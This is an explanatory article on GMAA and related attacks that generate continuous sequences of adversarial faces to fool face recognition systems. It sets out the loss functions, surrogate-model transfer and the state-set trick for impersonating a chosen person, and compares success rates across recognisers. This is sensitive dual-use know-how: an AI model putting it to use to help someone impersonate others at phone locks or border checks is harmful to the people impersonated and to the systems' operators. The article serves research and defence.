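# Continuous adversarial face sequences: attacks on face recognition along a learned manifold

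## How does a face recognition system decide, and what is an adversarial face?

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and decides whether they show the same person. It unlocks phones, checks travellers against their passports at border gates, and helps police search databases. An adversarial face is a photograph that someone has altered so that the software misidentifies the person, while a human viewer still sees the original person and notices nothing odd.

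Researchers have been making adversarial faces one at a time for about a decade. A newer group of attacks starts from one photograph and produces a family of adversarial faces that varies smoothly in a way a viewer can name, such as the strength of a smile. *Discrete Point-wise Attack Is Not Enough* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the central example, Generalized Manifold Adversarial Attack (GMAA), which varies the expression. If a recogniser fails all along a smooth path of ordinary-looking faces, its mistakes are hardly isolated, which would matter to anyone who tests or defends such a system.

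### From photograph to decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes a recognition pipeline in which a detector finds the face, an alignment step moves and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, and a neural network converts the aligned face into a list of numbers. Alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet recogniser from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test.

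The list of numbers is the embedding, also called a template or a feature vector, and 512 numbers is a common length. Developers first train a network to name the person in each of a large set of labelled photographs. They then use the output of its second-to-last layer, as *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) sets out, to represent any face, including faces of people who were not in the training set. The training rewards similar embeddings for different pictures of one person and dissimilar embeddings for different people. The network should therefore give nearly the same embedding whether a person smiles or frowns, and regardless of pose, lighting or anything that covers part of the face. An attack that varies expression changes the face in a way that the recogniser should ignore.

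No standard defines what the numbers in an embedding mean. Each developer builds its own network and keeps the details secret, as Grother, Ngan and Watson point out in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two recognisers can identify the same person in a picture and still produce entirely different embeddings of it.

To compare two faces, most current systems take the cosine similarity of their embeddings a and b:

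s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Some systems measure the distance between embeddings instead. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so both measures rank pairs by similarity in the same order. *ScoreShield* (2026) therefore treats them as interchangeable.

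The score is not a probability, though people often read it as one. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025), for instance, presents a cosine of 0.5 as "75% similarity". Rescaling cosines from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 gives that figure, but it doesn't measure the chance that two photographs show the same person.

The system accepts two faces as the same person when their score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. The system in that 2025 paper used 0.5, while the surveillance system in *City Sentinel* (2026) used 0.35, though both ran on ArcFace, a widely used recogniser. A pair that scored 0.4 would match only in the *City Sentinel* system.

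The same comparison serves two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the system compares the new image with the stored embedding for that identity. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, an introduction for general readers, uses unlocking a phone as its everyday example. In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares a face with a whole database, without a claimed identity, and returns a ranked list of candidates. In a sample list from Grother and colleagues, "Addis" comes first at 0.82 and "Bob" second at 0.44, and the threshold determines whether either counts as a match. *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, by Grother, Micheals and Phillips, treats verification as a special case of identification in which the database holds one person.

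Each person added to a database gives a stranger another chance to match. When the error rate is very low, the chance that a search returns a wrong person is roughly the one-to-one error rate times the number of people enrolled, according to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022). At one error in 100,000 comparisons, about one search in a hundred would return a wrong person from a database of 1,000 people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that this rule fails for some search algorithms because they do not simply run many separate comparisons. GMAA and most related attacks target verification, where the altered image has to pass as one chosen person.

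### False acceptances and successful attacks

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of image pairs showing different people that the system wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR but raises the false rejection rate. Recognisers distribute their scores differently, so a threshold of 0.3 may be strict for one and lax for another. A fair comparison therefore sets each recogniser's threshold to give the same FAR. NIST does this in its demographic tests of false positives, setting each algorithm's threshold to reach an overall rate of 0.00003. Li and colleagues measured their attacks at a FAR of 0.01, which is more than 300 times as high.

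The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), defines FAR over whole transactions, in which a user may get several attempts, and uses "false match rate" for single comparisons. But machine-learning papers commonly use FAR to mean the single-comparison rate, which is the one that matters for attacks.

Under either name, the rate covers only impostors who are not trying to fool the system. The standard excludes anyone who deliberately tries to subvert it, and NIST's glossary entry *False Match Rate (FMR)* describes the impostors as "zero-effort". A low FAR therefore means that strangers will rarely pass by chance, but it gives very little indication of how often attackers will. Researchers measure attackers' success with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that produce the attacker's intended result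 at a stated threshold.

The following example, with invented scores, shows how the verdict changes between two thresholds. Anna has enrolled in a system, and Ben wants to pass as her.

| Pair (all scores invented) | Score | Threshold 0.24 | Threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of Anna | 0.62 | accepted | accepted |
| Anna and an unaltered photograph of Ben | 0.08 | rejected | rejected |
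| Anna and an adversarial photograph of Ben | 0.31 | accepted | rejected |

The same altered image passes at a threshold of 0.24 and fails at 0.40, with no change to the network. Ben's ordinary photograph lies about 85 degrees from Anna's, the altered one about 72 degrees, and Anna's second photograph about 52 degrees. A threshold of 0.24 corresponds to 76 degrees, so the recogniser accepts Ben's altered photograph even though it is still much farther from Anna's than her own second photograph is. The stricter threshold could also reject Anna herself, for example if a badly lit photograph of her scored 0.35.

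An ASR should also be compared with a baseline, because some unaltered photographs match the target by chance. In the tests of *Adv-TGD* (2026), a text-guided face-editing attack, unaltered images from one dataset passed as the target in 0.80% of cases on FaceNet and 13.60% on MobileFace, a lightweight recogniser. A success rate of 20% would therefore be 19.2 percentage points above the baseline on FaceNet, but only 6.4 points above it on MobileFace.

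### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An impersonation attack, such as GMAA, tries to make one person's image match a chosen other person. It succeeds when the similarity to the target rises above the threshold. A dodging attack, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, tries to stop a person's image from matching that same person. It succeeds when the similarity to the attacker's own enrolled photograph falls below the threshold. A stricter threshold therefore makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Dodging also has defensive uses. *AuraMask* (2026) describes image filters for people who do not want a stranger to photograph them in the street and find their social media profile.

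Both kinds of attack must satisfy a condition on appearance. Otherwise, a plain photograph of Anna would count as a perfect attack by Ben. Older work keeps every pixel close to its original value, so that the change is too faint to see. GMAA belongs to a branch that drops this limit and requires only that the result look natural and still show the same person, which allows changes as visible as a new expression. The condition then depends on human judgement, or a substitute for it, and is harder to check.

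Attackers also differ in how much they know about the recogniser. An attacker with white-box access has its architecture and parameters, and can compute how a small change to any pixel would affect the similarity score. The attacker can then use ordinary optimisation, repeatedly adjusting the image a little in the direction that raises its similarity to the target. An attacker with black-box access cannot see the architecture or parameters. One option is to submit many trial images and learn from the results, but Li and colleagues consider this impractical because it requires repeated access to the system under attack.

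The other way is to prepare the images on a surrogate model, a recogniser the attacker can inspect, and hope that they also fool the one the attacker cannot inspect. Researchers call this transfer. It works because recognisers that learned the same task from similar photographs tend to share some weaknesses, but the success rate can fall sharply. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), dodging images made with a standard gradient method and MobileFace as the only surrogate succeeded 99.17% of the time on MobileFace and between 31% and 44% of the time on three other recognisers. For impersonation, the rate was 100% on MobileFace and between 38% and 70% on the others. A white-box success rate is therefore a poor guide to the black-box rate, and a fair test keeps at least one recogniser out of the preparation. Li and colleagues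 used three recognisers as surrogates and held back a fourth for the test.

### Why faces occupy a small part of pixel space

A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for recognisers, consists of 37,632 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nearly all of that space looks like random noise. A computer that picked every pixel value at random would practically never produce a face, because in a face each pixel constrains its neighbours, the two eyes resemble each other and the shadows match the position of the light. Photographs of faces differ in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Many of those differences come from identity, and others come from pose, lighting, age and expression.

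A manifold is a set that, seen from close up, looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, so two coordinates are enough to move about on it. By analogy, the semantic face manifold is the set of plausible faces that one can reach by varying meaningful factors such as pose, expression or age. This manifold is curved, so a straight line between two faces can leave it. For example, averaging a photograph of a person looking left with one of the same person looking right gives a double exposure, not a person looking ahead. The manifold is an idealisation, since nobody can write down its exact boundary, but it helps distinguish between ways of altering a photograph. Adding faint noise usually pushes the photograph slightly off the manifold, giving an image that no camera would produce, whereas an on-manifold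 adversarial example fools the recogniser while remaining a plausible photograph of a face.

Moving along the manifold requires coordinates, which a generative model can provide. The model turns a code, typically a few hundred numbers or more, into an image, and the space of possible codes is called its latent space. In a well-trained model, a small step in latent space changes the image slightly, and the points between two codes mostly produce plausible faces, whereas averaging the pixels of two faces produces a double exposure. Latent codes and embeddings are both lists of numbers that represent a face, but the recogniser computes an embedding from an image, while the generative model computes an image from a latent code.

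Two kinds of generative model matter for these attacks. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell them apart. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to attacks on recognisers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its developers have added to photographs. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps, often guided by text or a reference picture.

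Facial expressions have their own coordinate system. In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression down into action units, each a visible movement that one or a few muscles produce. One unit raises the cheeks and another pulls up the corners of the lips, and together they make a broad smile. An action unit (AU) vector, μ = (μ₁, …, μₙ), lists the strength of each movement. Halving the two smile entries gives a fainter smile. Li and colleagues labeled their training images with OpenFace, a free program that reads these strengths from photographs. Unlike the set of face images, the space of AU vectors is flat, so a straight line from one expression to another passes only through intermediate expressions.

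### One adversarial image and a family of them

Most attacks produce single images. A gradient attack turns one photograph of Ben into one altered photograph. An attack that transfers make-up from reference pictures gives Ben one adversarial face for each reference, but no faces in between. In GMAA, the generator takes Ben's photograph x and an AU vector μ, and returns an image G(x, μ) in which Ben wears the expression that μ describes. When x is fixed, each value of μ produces a face, and the face changes gradually as μ does.

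Li and colleagues observe that this yields an infinite number of adversarial examples. That number alone means little, because a recogniser's score changes continuously with the pixels. An image that scores 0.31 against a threshold of 0.24 already has infinitely many successful neighbours, all of them practically the same picture. Varying the AU vector can produce much larger differences, such as that between a scowl and a grin, and a viewer can describe what changed.

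An attack with a single image either succeeds or fails at a given threshold. With a family of faces, similarity to the target is a function of the expression, s(μ), and the attack succeeds for the set of values of μ at which s(μ) exceeds the threshold. That set may cover every expression, one connected range, or several separate ranges. Suppose, again with invented scores, that Ben's neutral face scores 0.31 and his grin only 0.22. At a threshold of 0.24, the attack works for the neutral face but stops working somewhere between it and the grin, even though the faces change smoothly from one to the other.

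## How does an attack generate a continuous sequence of adversarial faces?

GMAA was developed to address a weakness in most impersonation attacks, which tune the altered image against a single photograph of the target. The image often fails when a system compares it with a different photograph of the same person. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with TIP-IM, an earlier attack that adds faint noise. On the MobileFace recogniser, TIP-IM's images matched the photograph used for tuning 86% of the time, but another photograph of the same person only 22% of the time. An attacker rarely knows which photograph a system has on file, so the lower figure is more realistic.

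Li and colleagues blame overfitting. An image tuned to one photograph takes on features of that photograph, such as the expression or make-up, as well as features of the person. In the invented example of Anna and Ben, two photographs of Anna scored 0.62 against each other, and Ben's altered photograph scored 0.31 against the first of them. If the rest of Ben's embedding is unrelated to Anna, his expected score against her second photograph is the product of those two numbers, about 0.19. He would therefore probably fail the 0.24 threshold that he passed with the first photograph.

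### Earlier attacks that edit a face

GMAA combines parts of several older attacks that changed features a viewer can name. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) attacked a classifier that sorted faces by gender. Its generators take a photograph and a few numbers, each of which sets an attribute, such as eyeglasses, age or nose shape, anywhere from absent to present. The attack changes only these numbers, optimising them step by step until the predicted gender changes.

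The classifier's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 14% when the attack could alter only nose shape, and to between 1% and 3% when it could alter three attributes together. Taking the worst of ten random settings left accuracy above 80% in the same cases, so finding the failures usually required a search. The results also depended heavily on the generator, since a second one left accuracy at 70% even with five attributes. Each search ended at one setting and produced one face.

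Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, applied the idea to face recognisers, where the altered face has to match a particular person. They used StarGAN, a generator that can add or remove an attribute such as blonde hair or an open mouth. Let c be the attribute list of the original photograph x, and c′ the list with one attribute changed. The simpler of their two methods blends the lists, using a single number α between 0 and 1:

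x_adv = G(x, αc + (1 − α)c′)

The other method blends the generator's feature maps, the grids of numbers that it computes on the way from the input image to the output image. If f and f′ are the feature maps for c and c′, the blend is

f_adv = β ⊙ f + (1 − β) ⊙ f′

where β holds a separate weight for every entry of the grid and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The attack adjusts β to bring the face's embedding close to the target's, with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring weights. At a false acceptance rate of 0.001, blending the feature maps succeeded in 100% of cases on one of their recognisers. Blending the attribute lists succeeded in 0.08%.

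An AU vector is also a short list of attributes, so the second figure is relevant to GMAA. When an ordinary editor gradually changes a face from one state to another, the face almost never matches a chosen stranger. The comparison is imperfect because Qiu and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, while an AU vector has many entries. Still, it suggests that changing the expression alone is a very weak attack, and that something else must make a whole family of faces match the target. In GMAA, this is the training, which teaches the generator to make every face it produces resemble the target to a recogniser.

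Expressions weren't an especially promising choice of attribute either. At the stricter rate of 0.0001, Qiu and colleagues' attack succeeded less than half the time when it edited a face to have a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows, and more often when it added pale skin or eyeglasses. They concluded that their recognisers were more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. *Adv-Attribute*, a later attack built on the StyleGAN face generator, includes a procedure for selecting which attributes to edit for different targets.

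SemanticAdv optimises every face separately. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a generator, AMT-GAN, which once trained needs no optimisation for a new photograph. AMT-GAN takes a photograph and a reference picture of someone wearing make-up, and returns the first person in the second person's make-up, altered so that recognisers match the face to a chosen target. Hu and colleagues intended it to protect people who post photographs online, since a tracker would match their faces to somebody else.

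Make-up generators usually learn without before-and-after pictures of the same person. They use a cycle check, in which the generator adds make-up to a photograph, removes it, and compares the result with the original. With adversarial make-up, the generator has difficulty processing the face it has just altered, so the restored picture may differ greatly from the original. Hu and colleagues added a second network that removes the adversarial effect before the generator removes the make-up.

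### Two averages in the objective

These attacks all aim at a single photograph of the target. Let t be that photograph, C the function that turns an image into an embedding, and θ the adjustable weights of the generator G. Li and colleagues write the usual point-wise objective as

minimise over θ: Dist(C(t), C(x′)), where x′ = G(x; θ)

Dist measures how far apart two embeddings are. GMAA replaces this with

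minimise over θ: E[Dist(C(tᵢ), C(x′))], with tᵢ drawn from S and x′ drawn from M

E is an average over random draws. The state set S contains several images of the target with different expressions. The adversarial manifold M is the family of faces that the generator makes from x as the AU vector varies. The new objective therefore contains two averages, one over pictures of Anna and one over pictures of Ben.

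If all embeddings have length one, Ben's average cosine similarity to several of Anna's photographs equals his cosine similarity to the mean of their embeddings, apart from a constant factor. Training on a state set therefore pulls Ben's embedding toward the centre of Anna's embeddings, where the peculiarities of individual photographs partly cancel out.

Suppose Anna has seven photographs in the state set and an eighth on file at the bank, and any two of them score 0.62 against each other. The eighth then scores about 0.76 against the centre of the other seven. If Ben reaches 0.31 against that centre, his expected score against the bank's photograph is 0.23, compared with 0.19 when the attack aimed at a single picture. He still falls just short of the 0.24 threshold, but the same gain would push many faces near the threshold over it.

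For each training photograph, the procedure draws a random AU vector, so the generator can't specialise in one expression. But the objective averages scores over Ben's faces, so a high score with one expression can offset a low score with another. A family that scores 0.40 with a neutral face and 0.20 with a grin has the same average as one that scores 0.30 with both, so the objective doesn't favour the second family, even though only the second succeeds with both expressions at a threshold of 0.24.

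Each average can be used without the other. Li and colleagues use the name Manifold Adversarial Attack (MAA) for the version that produces a family of faces but aims at one photograph of the target. They also add the state set to older attacks and mark the results with the prefix "G-".

| | Separate adversarial images | Continuous family of expressions |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph of the target | TIP-IM, AMT-GAN | MAA |
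| State set of the target | G-TIP-IM, G-AMT-GAN | GMAA |

Only the state set directly addresses the failure on unseen photographs, because giving Ben more expressions adds no information about how Anna looks in her other pictures. Li and colleagues argue that the family of expressions still strengthens the attack, as varied training data strengthens a model. This is plausible but has to be measured separately.

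### How a network edits an expression

GMAA takes its method of changing expressions from *GANimation* (Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues, 2018). Earlier editors such as StarGAN learned expressions as categories, so a dataset with eight labelled emotions gave eight expressions and no reliable way to produce half a smile. Real faces vary much more. *GANimation* cites about 30 action units (AUs) tied to particular muscles, and more than 7,000 observed combinations of them. It therefore gives its generator a vector of AUs, with each entry scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

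The generator doesn't paint a whole new photograph. It produces a colour image, K, and a mask, A, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and combines them with the input image I:

I_new = (1 − A) · K + A · I

The original pixel stays where the mask is 1, and the new colour replaces it where the mask is 0. To raise the corners of the mouth, the network needs to repaint the mouth and cheeks but can copy the hair, glasses and background unchanged. Li and colleagues use the same formula with the meaning of the mask reversed.

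Pumarola and colleagues had no pairs of pictures showing one person with two known expressions, so they trained the network on 200,000 separate photographs with four kinds of loss. The first uses a critic to reward realistic images. The second uses another output of the critic, which estimates the AU vector of the generated face, and penalises any difference from the requested vector. The third keeps the mask smooth and stops it from becoming 1 everywhere, which would return the input unchanged. The fourth compares the original photograph with a version whose expression has been changed and then changed back, which discourages the network from turning the person into someone else.

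To move from an original expression y to a new one y′, the editor takes the blend αy′ + (1 − α)y as input and renders one face for each value of α. Pumarola and colleagues produced smooth transitions this way. When they set an action unit to zero strength, the editor returned a copy of the input. With extreme expressions, the mask sometimes failed and left parts of the face transparent. The editor is not adversarial, and face recognition should still match the edited faces to the same person.

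### What GMAA's generator has to satisfy

GMAA trains its own generator to do the editing and the attack at once. Given a photograph x with AU vector μ⁰ and a randomly drawn vector μ, its output x̂ = G(x, μ) should look like a real photograph, show the requested expression, still look like Ben to a person, and look like Anna to a recogniser. Each requirement has its own loss, and training minimises their sum:

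L_G = L_critic + L_AU + L_exp + L_adv

**Realism.** A critic D gives each image a score. Li and colleagues print its loss as

λ_c(1 − D(x))² + λ_c D(x̂)² + λ_gp(|∇D(x̃)| − 1)²

and the generator's loss as

L_critic = λ_c(1 − D(x̂))²

The λ symbols are fixed weights. The critic is trained to score real photographs as 1 and generated ones as 0, while the generator is trained to produce images that the critic scores as 1. The last term of the critic's loss, where x̃ is a random blend of a real and a generated image, keeps the critic's score from changing too steeply or too gently as the image changes.

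Li and colleagues call this WGAN-GP (Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty), but the printed loss combines that gradient penalty with a least-squares GAN loss. The least-squares loss uses squared distances from target scores of 1 and 0. A Wasserstein critic has no target scores and instead widens the gap between its average scores for real and generated images, as the critic loss in GANimation does. The printed combination may train well, but rebuilding GMAA from the equations would produce a different critic than rebuilding it from the text.

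**Expression.** An AU predictor, P, shares some of the critic's parameters and estimates an AU vector from an image. It learns from real photographs with OpenFace labels, by minimising λ_AU|P(x) − μ⁰|². The generator then has to satisfy the predictor:

L_AU = λ_AU|P(x̂) − μ|²

This loss penalises the generator when the predictor detects a different expression from the one requested. The generator could in principle learn to lower the loss without showing the right expression, since it is also being trained to deceive other networks. Li and colleagues checked this with OpenFace, which was not the network being trained. *Supplementary Materials of Discrete Point-wise Attack Is Not Enough* (2023) reports a mean squared error of 0.358 between the requested AU vectors and those that OpenFace detected, compared with 0.555 without the predictor. The predictor clearly helps, though the faces still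 don't show exactly the expressions requested.

**Appearance.** The critic and the predictor would both accept a realistic stranger with the right smile. To keep Ben recognisable to people, GMAA uses four expression editors, trained beforehand and similar in structure to GANimation. A global editor, E, edits the whole face, and three local editors, E_j, handle the eyes, nose and mouth. Their output shows what an honest edit of Ben's photograph would look like, and the generator has to stay close to it:

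L_exp = λ_g SSIM(x̂, E(x, μ)) + λ_l Σ_j MSE(crop_j(x̂), E_j(crop_j(x), μ))

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the patterns of brightness and contrast in two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels, and crop_j cuts out one region of the face. The global editor guides the overall layout of the face but tends to blur details, and the local editors correct this blurring. When Li and colleagues removed the local editors, the faces looked worse and the expression error rose to 0.628, a larger increase than when they removed the AU predictor.

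The SSIM term appears to have the wrong sign. SSIM rises as two images become more alike, so minimising it would push the generated face away from the honest edit. A loss would normally use 1 − SSIM or −SSIM. The supplement doesn't correct or explain the equation, but this is probably a notation error, since a generator trained to reduce structural similarity would be unlikely to produce the intact faces that Li and colleagues show.

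The editors also help GMAA avoid the difficulty that Hu and colleagues met. These separate networks produce the clean comparison picture and take no part in the attack. GMAA's generator loss has no cycle check, so the generator never has to turn its adversarial faces back into the original photograph.

**The attack.** The remaining loss makes recognisers see Anna. MAA uses K surrogate models, with embedding functions C₁ to C_K, and a single photograph t of the target:

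L_adv = (λ_adv / K) Σ_k [1 − cos(C_k(t), C_k(T(x̂)))]

Each bracket shrinks as the generated face's similarity to the target rises. Averaging over the surrogates favours changes that affect several recognisers, which helps the attack transfer. T is a random transformation that, with a set probability, resizes the face and pads the edges or adds noise. As a result, a change that works only at one size or only in a clean image does little to shrink the brackets.

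Li and colleagues took this part from AMT-GAN, in which Hu and colleagues used resizing and noise because both weaken alterations that transfer poorly between recognisers. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025) still describes transfer as limited and counts augmentation, the use of altered copies during an attack, among the most effective ways to improve it. Li and colleagues also used the same transformations and surrogates for every older attack in their comparison, so these can't by themselves explain an advantage for MAA.

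GMAA changes only the target in this loss. Instead of one photograph t, it averages over photographs tᵢ from the state set:

L_adv = E over tᵢ in S of (λ_adv / K) Σ_k [1 − cos(C_k(tᵢ), C_k(T(x̂)))]

MAA and GMAA differ only in this replacement. Li and colleagues could easily add the state set to TIP-IM and AMT-GAN because any attack that scores its images against one target photograph can score them against several.

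GMAA's loss has no threshold, so it keeps falling as a face that already matches the target becomes more similar to it. SemanticAdv's loss stops falling once the embedding comes within a set distance of the target's. GMAA's approach gives some faces a margin over the recognition system's matching threshold, which should help when a system uses a stricter one. However, the generator can also lower its loss by improving these faces while a difficult expression stays below the matching threshold.

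### How the requirements pull against each other

The appearance loss and the attack loss conflict. A non-adversarial edit of Ben's photograph should still match Ben, and a face that matches Anna perfectly would, in the simplest case, look like Anna. For every expression, the generator has to find changes that people hardly notice but that strongly affect recognisers' output.

It helps to think of each generated face as the sum of two images:

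G(x, μ) = E(x, μ) + δ(x, μ)

E(x, μ) is the image of Ben with only the requested expression changed. The remainder, δ(x, μ), is everything else the generator changed, including whatever makes the recogniser identify him as Anna. If Qiu and colleagues' result for attribute lists carries over to AU vectors, the change of expression contributes very little to the match with Anna, and δ accounts for nearly all of it. GMAA would then be more like a noise attack than its smiling faces suggest. The main difference is that δ has no fixed size limit and may follow the features of the face.

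The remainder also has to change with the expression. When Ben opens his mouth, his lips and cheeks move to other pixels, so an alteration computed for his neutral face may be in the wrong place. The generator learns to produce a suitable δ for each expression by training on random AU vectors. This is the practical advantage over running SemanticAdv separately for many expressions, which might give unrelated alterations for two nearly identical smiles.

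Li and colleagues set the weights at 250 for the expression loss, 25 for the attack loss and 20 for each part of the appearance loss. The requirements can't be ranked by these weights, because the losses use different scales. A face that scores 0.08 against Anna on every surrogate, as Ben's unaltered photograph did in the invented example, adds 25 × 0.92 = 23 to the total loss. Raising the score to 0.31 reduces that to about 17. The generator will make this change if the realism, expression and appearance terms together rise by less than about 6. A larger attack weight would increase similarity but make the faces look stranger.

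### One face from neutral to happy

Suppose the generator has finished training with Anna as the target, and Ben supplies a neutral photograph. Let μ_N be the AU vector of his neutral face and μ_H that of a broad smile. A sweep from one to the other uses the vectors

μ(a) = (1 − a)μ_N + aμ_H, with a running from 0 to 1

In a simple case, every entry of μ_N is 0, and μ_H has 0.8 for raising the cheeks, 1.0 for pulling up the corners of the lips and 0 for everything else. At a = 0.25, the generator receives 0.2 and 0.25 for those two movements, and Ben begins to smile. At a = 0.5, it receives 0.4 and 0.5, and his cheeks begin to press up under his eyes. At a = 1, he grins.

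The generator produces each face in one pass. This step uses neither Anna's photographs nor the surrogate models, because their influence is already in the generator's weights. Changing a in smaller steps makes the sequence smoother. Li and colleagues illustrate MAA with a sequence of 20 faces whose expression changes from neutral to disgust, then happiness, then surprise.

The first face in the sweep has the same expression as Ben's original photograph but is already altered. GANimation returns the input when the target expression matches it, whereas GMAA's generator adds its alteration whatever the expression. Without that alteration, a recogniser would identify the neutral face as Ben. Each face in the sequence therefore differs slightly from an ordinary photograph of Ben with the same expression.

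The sweep is also only one path through the family. An AU vector has many entries, so the attacker could raise Ben's eyebrows while he smiles, or go from neutral to happy by way of surprise. A straight line between two expressions gives plausible blends for a smile, but some other combinations of muscle movements look strange or never occur on real faces. Pumarola and colleagues saw their editor fail on extreme expressions, so GMAA's faces are probably also least convincing at extreme AU values.

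The AU vector controls Ben's expression but not whom he impersonates. The generator doesn't take the target's photograph as input, and Anna's photographs affect it only through the loss during training. Someone who wanted Ben to pass as Clara would have to retrain the generator with Clara's photographs. But a different attacker can use the generator trained for Anna without further training, and Li and colleagues tested it on photographs they had kept out of the training set.

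### Making a state set from one photograph

In their main test, Li and colleagues built the state set from real photographs in the Radboud Faces Database, which shows people posing with known expressions. They used one photograph each for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Most attackers would not have such a collection, and many face datasets hold only one or two pictures of each person.

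When only one photograph of the target exists, GMAA generates the others. Training without L_adv produces an ordinary expression editor, because the remaining losses require only a realistic face of the same person with the requested expression. Li and colleagues give this editor the single photograph of the target, Anna, together with AU vectors for common expressions, and use the resulting images as the state set. They then train the attacking generator, which has the same design but includes L_adv, to edit Ben's face against that set.

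The generated set improved the attack on both recognisers that Li and colleagues tested, but it can't fully replace real photographs. Its pictures are all edited from one original, so they tend to share that original's lighting, camera angle and hairstyle. Averaging their embeddings can cancel the effect of Anna's expression, which a good recogniser mostly ignores anyway, but not the effects of lighting and angle. If the editor leaves the same flaw in every picture, the attack will target that flaw too.

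## How often do the generated faces succeed, and where does the gain come from?

Li and colleagues (2023) first compared MAA, which makes a family of faces but aims at one photograph of the target, with five older attacks. They then added the state set to MAA and to two of the older attacks and measured the change. The second experiment gives a fairly clear estimate of what the state set contributes, but the contribution of the continuous family is much harder to work out from their results.

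### How the tests worked

The test faces came from two public collections. CelebA-HQ holds 30,000 high-quality photographs, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) holds 13,233 taken in more varied conditions. Li and colleagues removed every photograph whose OpenFace confidence score for the action units was below 95%. They then set aside a random tenth of each collection for testing and trained on the rest. The filter probably removed many blurred or partly hidden faces, so the results apply mainly to clear photographs.

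The targets were four pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person. The attack was trained on one photograph from each pair and tested on the other, so even the main results involve a photograph of the target that the attack had not seen.

Li and colleagues held out each of four recognisers (IRSE50, IR152, FaceNet and MobileFace) in turn and used the other three as surrogates. An attack succeeded if the held-out recogniser accepted the face at a FAR of 0.01. Since MAA can make any number of faces from one photograph, the researchers drew one random AU vector for each test photograph and scored only the resulting face. This makes the comparison fair to the older attacks, but a success rate pooled over many people doesn't show whether one person's whole sequence would succeed.

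### MAA against older attacks

Two of the older attacks are general-purpose gradient methods. PGD (projected gradient descent) adjusts the pixels step by step and moves them back whenever they get too far from the original. MI-FGSM works similarly but adds momentum to its steps, which makes it less sensitive to the peculiarities of a single surrogate model. Each table cell gives the success rate on CelebA-HQ and then on LFW, in per cent.

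| Attack | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | 3.68 / 3.20 | 3.08 / 0.06 | 1.31 / 0.04 | 8.43 / 5.00 |
| PGD | 24.20 / 31.30 | 13.37 / 10.20 | 5.86 / 7.40 | 28.72 / 33.50 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.90 / 38.20 | 20.76 / 14.20 | 9.25 / 7.60 | 40.48 / 39.40 |
| SemanticAdv | 26.53 / 33.60 | 10.24 / 10.40 | 7.80 / 8.80 | 55.32 / 37.40 |
| TIP-IM | 44.20 / 32.80 | 16.09 / 15.20 | 14.46 / 13.00 | 65.36 / 79.00 |
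| AMT-GAN | 51.06 / 40.72 | 15.63 / 25.23 | 11.63 / 13.89 | 33.27 / 35.67 |
| MAA | 60.40 / 55.80 | 29.43 / 29.20 | 18.91 / 18.00 | 56.13 / 60.80 |

MAA had the highest success rate on three of the four recognisers in both collections. On MobileFace, TIP-IM beat it by 9 percentage points on CelebA-HQ and 18 on LFW, although TIP-IM makes separate noisy images. Averaged over the four recognisers, MAA succeeded about 41% of the time on each collection and TIP-IM 35%, a modest lead that depends on which recognisers are included.

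The rates also differ much more between recognisers than between the better attacks. MAA fooled IRSE50 more than three times as often as FaceNet. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognisers, offers a partial explanation. It found that images prepared on other recognisers easily fool lightweight networks, which fits the high rates on MobileFace. It also found that images prepared on FaceNet transferred worst to the others, and links this to FaceNet's different architecture and training method. These differences would plausibly also protect FaceNet from images prepared on the other three.

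The first row of the table raises a doubt about the thresholds. At a FAR of 0.01, about 1% of unaltered photographs should pass as the target, but 8.43% passed on MobileFace with CelebA-HQ and only 0.04% on FaceNet with LFW. Some departure from 1% is normal with four targets, because some people resemble more strangers than others do. But papers on these attacks also tend to reuse thresholds, and a threshold that gives a FAR of 0.01 on one collection of faces may not do so on another. For example, *Flux-Guard* (2026), a diffusion-based attack, uses fixed thresholds of 0.241 for IRSE50, 0.167 for IR152, 0.409 for FaceNet and 0.302 for MobileFace.

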